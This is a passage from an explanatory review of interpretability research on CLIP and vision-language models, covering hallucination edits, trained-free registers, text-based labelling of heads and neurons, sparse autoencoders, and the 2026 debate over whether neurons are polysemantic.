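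Unlike the Waterbirds repair, the attack also discovers errors, since the researchers chose the classes but did not know in advance which objects would cause confusion. They propose training CLIP on the misleading images as a defence, which would repair the errors the attack found, but they did not test this.

### Removing invented objects from captions

Gandelsman's later work turned to vision-language models, which generate text about images. In these models, an image encoder such as CLIP produces a vector for each image patch, and a language model processes those vectors along with the user's question.

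In *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*, Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of hallucination inside two vision-language models, LLaVA and InstructBLIP. A language model produces its next word by converting its final vector into a probability for every word in its vocabulary. The researchers applied the same step to the vectors for the image patches in every layer. They used the highest probability of an object's name at any patch as a measure of the model's internal confidence that the object was present. This measure was usually higher for objects in the image than for absent ones, and it detected hallucinations much better than the word's probability when the model wrote the caption.

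They then removed the suspect objects. If k is the vector for a patch and t is the vector for the object's name, the edit is

new k = k − α · (k · t / ‖t‖²) · t,

which they apply only when k · t is positive. With α = 1, this removes exactly the part of k that points along t. For example, if k is (3, 1) and t is (1, 0), the result is (0, 1). The researchers used larger values, 1.5 for InstructBLIP and 3.5 for LLaVA, so the edited vector points away from the word. If α is too large, the captions turn into nonsense.

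When the researchers specified which objects were hallucinated, applying the edit to one object at a time removed 83% of the hallucinations from InstructBLIP's captions and 86% from LLaVA's. The same edit removed only 16% and 7%, respectively, of the objects that were actually in the picture. This makes the method practical, because mistakenly flagging a real object usually doesn't remove it from the caption.

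The full method, which has to detect the hallucinations itself, gave these results on 500 images (number of hallucinated objects):

| Method | InstructBLIP | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 564 | 583 |
| Greedy decoding | 512 | 532 |
| OPERA | 472 | 462 |
| Beam search with edits | 419 | 444 |

The paper reports reductions of 25.7% and 23.8% relative to beam search, a way of generating text that tracks several candidate sentences at once. This comparison is a fair way to isolate the effect of the edits, since the method also uses beam search. But beam search hallucinated more than greedy decoding, which picks the most likely word each time. Compared with OPERA, an existing method for reducing hallucinations, the edits removed a further 11% for InstructBLIP and 4% for LLaVA.

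This method uses words differently from the CLIP papers. It needs a name for whatever it removes, but no description of what a head or neuron does. The object's name picks out a direction, and the edit removes that direction from the image vectors, so the process needs no human judgment about labels. Jiang and colleagues focused on 80 common types of object, and they warn that the method may struggle with longer or more abstract phrases.

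They also used the internal confidence for segmentation. It scored 54.3 mIoU on ImageNet-segmentation, compared with 53.6 for the patch method with the same image encoder, so the language model's layers added very little.

### A repair that didn't need words

The most successful of the later repairs addresses a fault that isn't tied to any concept. In many vision transformers, a few patches, usually in uninformative areas such as a plain background, acquire vectors far longer than the rest. These outliers lose the information about their own part of the image and attract much of the class token's attention, so the model's attention maps are full of misleading spots. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) proposed adding extra vectors, called registers, to hold the outliers. This works, but developers have to train the model with the registers from the start.

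In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025), Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, with Gandelsman as senior author, found a way to add a register to a model that has already been trained. They looked for neurons that were consistently very active wherever an outlier appeared, and found that a small number of them determined its position. In a version of CLIP, they used ten. They then added an empty vector to the input, copied each neuron's highest activation to it, and set that neuron's activation to zero everywhere else. This moved the outliers out of the image and into the new vector. Doing the same with random neurons had little effect.

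Understanding what the outliers do for the model mattered in choosing a repair. Switching off the neurons that cause them, the obvious repair, reduced CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet by about 20%, because later layers depend on the outliers. Moving the outliers left accuracy unchanged.

The benefits vary a lot between models and tasks. DINOv2, a vision model that learns from images alone, improved most at finding objects without labels. On one standard dataset, the share of images in which it correctly located an object rose from 32.2% to 53.8%, close to the 56.2% of a DINOv2 trained with registers. CLIP's score on this task barely changed, from 30.8% to 30.9%. But segmentation using CLIP's attention maps improved from 34.7 to 40.0 mIoU, while pixel accuracy fell slightly.

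The researchers also used the neurons to make CLIP ignore text. If someone writes "taxi" on a mug, CLIP may classify the mug as a taxi. On about 1,000 such images, CLIP made this kind of mistake 50.5% of the time. Moving the outliers onto the text reduced this to 7.5%, because an outlier wipes out the information in its patch. Painting over the text with a flat color reduced it to 7.6%. Both methods need separate software to find the text first, so the edit has no real practical advantage over painting. It is more useful as evidence that the researchers understood what the neurons do.

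Jiang and colleagues found and edited these neurons without text descriptions. They searched using only the size of the neurons' activations, and DINOv2 has no text encoder to describe them with. They conclude that "not all neurons have a feature-related role", and that looking for image features that match a neuron's activity would never have revealed these neurons.

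## Where do explanations in words fall short?

Gandelsman and his co-authors can convincingly describe some parts of CLIP, but not all, with a few short texts. The other parts may have no role that a phrase could capture, or they may have one that the method fails to name. The resulting list of texts often doesn't show which is true.

### Heads without a clear role

In 2023, Gandelsman and colleagues acknowledged that the texts for some attention heads have no common theme. They suggested that such a head may have no coherent role, may have a role that no text in the pool describes, or may work together with other heads so that only their combined output makes sense.

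The paper doesn't test which reason applies to which head, and each would need a different remedy. If the pool lacks the right texts, researchers can add them. If heads work in groups, researchers could run TEXTSPAN on the sum of several heads' outputs, but the 64 heads in the last four layers give 2,016 pairs and more than 40,000 groups of three to consider. If a head has no coherent role, no list of texts will describe it, and researchers would need to describe some other unit.

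For heads that do have a theme, the paper shows which patches of an image push the head's output towards a given text. The patches that pushed a location head towards "Photo taken in Paris, France" were the ones showing the Eiffel Tower. This is good evidence for that head's label, but the paper gives only examples.

Other researchers have scored the labels more systematically. *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (2024) applied TEXTSPAN to six versions of CLIP. The researchers labelled five heads by hand, and ChatGPT labelled the rest using those examples. They then measured entanglement, which is how much different heads overlap in the properties they capture. The two large models scored about 0.35 and the four smaller ones between 0.44 and 0.54, so heads in the larger models seem to be more specialised.

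This score, like the one in *Pruning the Paradox*, starts from TEXTSPAN's own texts. Both can therefore show that a head's texts agree with each other, but not that the head behaves as the texts suggest. Ablating the location heads on Waterbirds was a better test because it used the heads' labels to predict a change in the model's behavior.

### When the right words are missing

TEXTSPAN and the method for neurons can only return texts from a fixed pool. If nothing in the pool fits, they still return the texts that score highest, and a reader may find a theme in them that isn't there.

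A larger pool of descriptions doesn't always solve the problem. Bu and Gandelsman found that the direction of their butterfly-clothing pair was much less similar to the text "butterfly clothing" than to "butterfly" alone. Because of how CLIP represents the phrase, the algorithm would have chosen the vaguer description even if the exact one had been in the pool.

Their other examples show how unpredictable the words can be:

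| Unit | What its top images show | Its top words |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 2384 | Routers | "kobe", "alfa" (negative), "redmond" |
| The same neuron through head 35 | Routers | "routers", "tutorials" (negative), "spur" (negative) |
| Neuron 1300 | People | "smileys", "masterpieces", "affiliated" |
| The same neuron through head 46 | People | "cnn", "cto" (negative), "varsity" (negative) |

You would not guess from the words for neuron 2384 alone that it responds to routers. Looking at one attention head at a time produced the right word for that neuron, but it didn't help with the neuron that responds to people.

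Finding the parts of a model that match a word seems to work better than finding words that describe a part. Bu and Gandelsman picked the five neuron-head pairs closest to "yellow" and the five closest to "convertible", then measured how much these pairs contributed to each image in a dataset of car photographs. The contributions correlated fairly well with the real labels, averaging 0.85 for yellow cars and 0.71 for convertibles. This task is easier because the user has already chosen the concept, and the pairs may also respond to other things.

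Gandelsman's method requires a model with a shared image-text space, which DINOv2, for example, lacks. For models without one, researchers can show a vision-language model the images that most activate a neuron and ask what they have in common. This works for any vision model and doesn't need a pool of candidate descriptions, but it describes what activates the neuron, while Gandelsman's method describes what the neuron contributes to the output.

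### What the decomposition leaves out

The 2023 paper covers only direct effects, which it lists as a limitation. Analyzing second-order effects fills part of the gap, but Gandelsman and colleagues acknowledge that this still leaves out a neuron's influence on other neurons and on the attention patterns of later heads.

A method that ignores which patches the attention heads weight most could miss a neuron's entire function. For example, a neuron might mark patches containing faces so that later heads give them more weight. If it added almost nothing directly to the final vector, the method would treat it as unimportant. The neurons that produce outlier patches in vision transformers are a real case, since much of their influence comes from increasing the attention those patches receive.

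Bu and Gandelsman's method has a narrower reach still, because it can't explain how the ResNet's earlier blocks produced what the last one receives.

### Smaller units

Bu and Gandelsman use neuron-head pairs because they think heads and whole neurons are both too coarse. Their ResNet has only 48 heads in its attention layer, far fewer than the number of concepts CLIP has learned, so each head must represent many of them. When they ran TEXTSPAN on one head, the top words were "slr", "vantage" and "jetta", which are a type of camera, a viewpoint and a Volkswagen. This supports the first of the 2023 explanations, that some heads have no single coherent property, at least for this kind of network.

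Some pairs are still polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. Bu and Gandelsman compared pairs with neurons by taking the ten images to which each pair or neuron contributed most and measuring how tightly CLIP's vectors for those images cluster. Many more pairs than neurons had tight clusters. But there are 48 times as many pairs, so the higher count doesn't show that a typical pair is less polysemantic than a typical neuron.

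Pairs also make the labelling problem bigger. The researchers looked for concepts like butterfly clothing in six neurons by asking ChatGPT to compare each pair's top images with the neuron's own, then inspecting the most promising cases themselves.

The segmentation results suggest that a concept is spread over many pairs. On the PASCAL Context dataset, using the 100 pairs closest to a class name gave 20.0 mIoU. Using 20,000 gave 26.2, although most of the extra pairs are much less similar to the name. An earlier method on the same network reached 22.8, and a method for vision transformers reached 40.1.

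### Training a new set of features

Another response is to train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to find units that are easier to interpret. It takes a vector x from inside the model and rebuilds it from a large dictionary of learned directions, called features:

x ≈ f₁ n₁ + f₂ n₂ + … + b,

where each n is a feature's direction, each f is how active that feature is for this input, and b is a constant vector. Training penalizes the difference between x and its reconstruction, and it also penalizes the total activity of the features, which pushes most of them to zero for any given input. The dictionary has far more features than x has dimensions. It therefore has room for one feature for cars and another for boats, even if a single neuron in CLIP responds to both.

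Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on every layer of a small CLIP. Gandelsman was one of the nine authors. To find out what a feature does, they set it to a very high value on every image patch and recorded how this changed the probabilities CLIP gave to about 5,000 words.

They call the sum of the squared changes the feature's steerability. If nearly all the probability moves to one word, steerability is close to 1. If it spreads evenly over ten words, steerability is about 10 × 0.1² = 0.1, the threshold they used. Of 12,000 features from layer 11, 1,322 passed, and about 100 of those moved essentially all the probability to one concept.

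Neurons passed at a similar rate, and the share that passed was usually 10 to 15% across the deeper layers. The advantage of features is that they are more numerous and varied. When a quarter of each was sampled, steering neurons reached about 50 of the words, while steering features reached about 550. Part of this difference must come from the size of the dictionary, since a quarter of the features is a much larger sample than a quarter of the neurons.

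Most features therefore failed the test, and Joseph and colleagues suggest reasons much like those in the 2023 paper. The features may not affect CLIP's output, they may need to act with other features, or the vocabulary may lack the right words. A good score doesn't guarantee a single clear meaning, because a feature that equally promotes "carrot" and "organization" gets the same score as one that promotes two near-synonyms.

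Reading the features could also take a lot of work. Each image patch typically activated 300 to 700 of them, compared with 20 to 50 for each word or word fragment in the language model GPT-2. A full account of one patch would therefore list several hundred features, even if each had a good name.

The features were still useful for repairing CLIP. By suppressing selected features, the researchers made CLIP rely less on backgrounds in the Waterbirds dataset and made it harder to fool with text written on an image. Their defence against such text beat the best existing methods. Suppression worked best in the middle layers, which a method based on direct effects largely leaves out.

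### Do neurons have one job or several?

Neuron-head pairs and sparse autoencoders are both attempts to get around polysemantic neurons. The usual explanation for these neurons is superposition, the idea that a network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so unrelated concepts share neurons. Researchers have debated for years whether individual neurons carry meaning on their own, and the debate intensified in 2026, mostly over evidence from language models.

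Gandelsman's latest work on the question partly supports the usual view. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, a project Gandelsman supervised with two other researchers, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) studied what they call Rosetta Neurons, which behave similarly in separately trained models. To find them, they ran the same inputs through two models and correlated the activity of every neuron in one with that of every neuron in the other. Two neurons count as a Rosetta pair if each is the other's closest match.

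The number of Rosetta Neurons grew with the number of neurons in the models, x, according to

number of Rosetta Neurons = c · xᵅ,

with α between about 0.5 and 0.7 for both language and vision models. If α is 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has only about four times as many Rosetta Neurons, so their share falls by 60%. Untrained networks produced few matches and no trend.

Rosetta Neurons also became more selective as models grew, while other neurons did not. For vision models, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most activated a neuron and asked whether they shared a single visual feature. In larger versions of CLIP, the answer was yes for a larger share of Rosetta Neurons and a smaller share of other neurons.

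Rosetta Neurons can be highly selective. In a language model, the researchers used a single Rosetta Neuron to pick out JavaScript from code in several languages. It scored 0.98 on a measure where 1 is perfect, while another neuron that responded to JavaScript but wasn't a Rosetta Neuron scored 0.09.

Dravid and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model of superposition. They rank features by importance and assume the feature at rank r is worth r^−β to the network, with β greater than 1. Making a feature cleaner has diminishing returns, and the total budget for doing so grows in proportion to the number of neurons, N. The best strategy is to give the most important features clean neurons and leave the rest mixed. The number of clean features then grows as N^(1/β), so the measured exponents correspond to a β of about 1.4 to 2. The model fits the data, but it assumes superposition,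 so the fit is not independent evidence for superposition.

In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and helped produce some of the original evidence for polysemantic neurons in the image model InceptionV1. The most famous of these neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape found in both.

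In his main experiment, he retrained InceptionV1 with modern improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. When he and his colleagues first studied the model, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. In the new version, he says, 99 to 100% are easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones had neurons for broad concepts, such as cars, while the larger ones had neurons for particular kinds of car.

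Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles. Many also have what he considers natural offshoots. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy". He concedes that the percentage depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one thing.

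Other researchers have found supporting evidence in language models:

- Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a set of units as the features of sparse autoencoders. Steinhardt, who co-wrote both of Gandelsman's main CLIP papers, is an author.
- Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, used written descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire on a passage. They were right 95% of the time, but the alternative was random text, which is fairly easy to rule out. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.
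- Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once.

Shone and Dunlap's approach is the closest to Gandelsman's. In one of their examples, a neuron in a Llama model fires for both a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs have little in common, but the neuron adds the word "John" in both cases. An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention the name.

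Critics think Cammarata has claimed too much. The same news report quotes Chris Potts of Stanford, who considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models. Hilton's point would hold even if most neurons had clear labels, because knowing what each neuron detects doesn't explain how the billions of connections between neurons produce an answer.

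Larger models also use more neurons for each prediction, so there are more parts to explain, even though those neurons are a smaller share of the model's total. Tigges and colleagues found that removing the weakest 92% of one model's neuron activations raised its loss, a measure of prediction error, by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), inneratom-ai applied the same limit on added loss to 23 models. The largest Gemma 3 model needed 21.5% of its neurons for each word or word fragment, compared with 37.9% for the smallest, but this was about twenty times as many neurons.

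### What would settle it

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, because they measured different things. A neuron can be clear without being a Rosetta Neuron. If one large model divides cars by body shape and another divides them by age, every neuron might have a good description, but few would match between the models. The shrinking share of Rosetta Neurons is therefore compatible with Cammarata's view. The two sides conflict over the effect of size, since GPT-5.4 judged that the remaining neurons in CLIP become less coherent as the model grows, while Cammarata found that his image models stayed legible at every size.

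Whether a neuron is polysemantic depends on what counts as a single feature. Gandelsman and colleagues call the CLIP neuron whose top words include "yacht" and "cabriolet" polysemantic, but Cammarata could call it a neuron for vehicles. The images Gandelsman and colleagues used to fool CLIP show that concepts overlap inside the model, but they don't resolve this question, because the overlap would happen whether the model had combined the concepts arbitrarily or because they were related.

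A better test would measure how well descriptions predict the activity of the same neurons, both Rosetta Neurons and the rest. Researchers could describe each neuron from one set of images, then use the description to predict its activity on new images, including ones that activate it weakly and near misses, such as a truck for a supposed car neuron. If the predictions were equally good for both groups and stayed good as models grew, that would favor Cammarata's view. If they got worse for the rest, that would favor superposition.

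Both sides could also be right about different parts of a network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that superposition occurs in the vectors that layers pass to one another but not in the neurons, because mixing concepts everywhere would create too much interference. Joseph and colleagues trained their autoencoders on those vectors, so the features they found could be useful even if CLIP's neurons don't mix concepts.

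Even with clean neurons, trained methods would still be needed for some purposes. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that individual neurons could steer language models about as well as trained methods. But the neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, though better than keyword search.

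Most of this evidence comes from language models or InceptionV1, and neither has CLIP's combination of a vision transformer and a text encoder. Researchers could still test Cammarata's explanation on CLIP. If it is right, a better architecture should make CLIP's neurons easier to interpret, even with the same size and training data.
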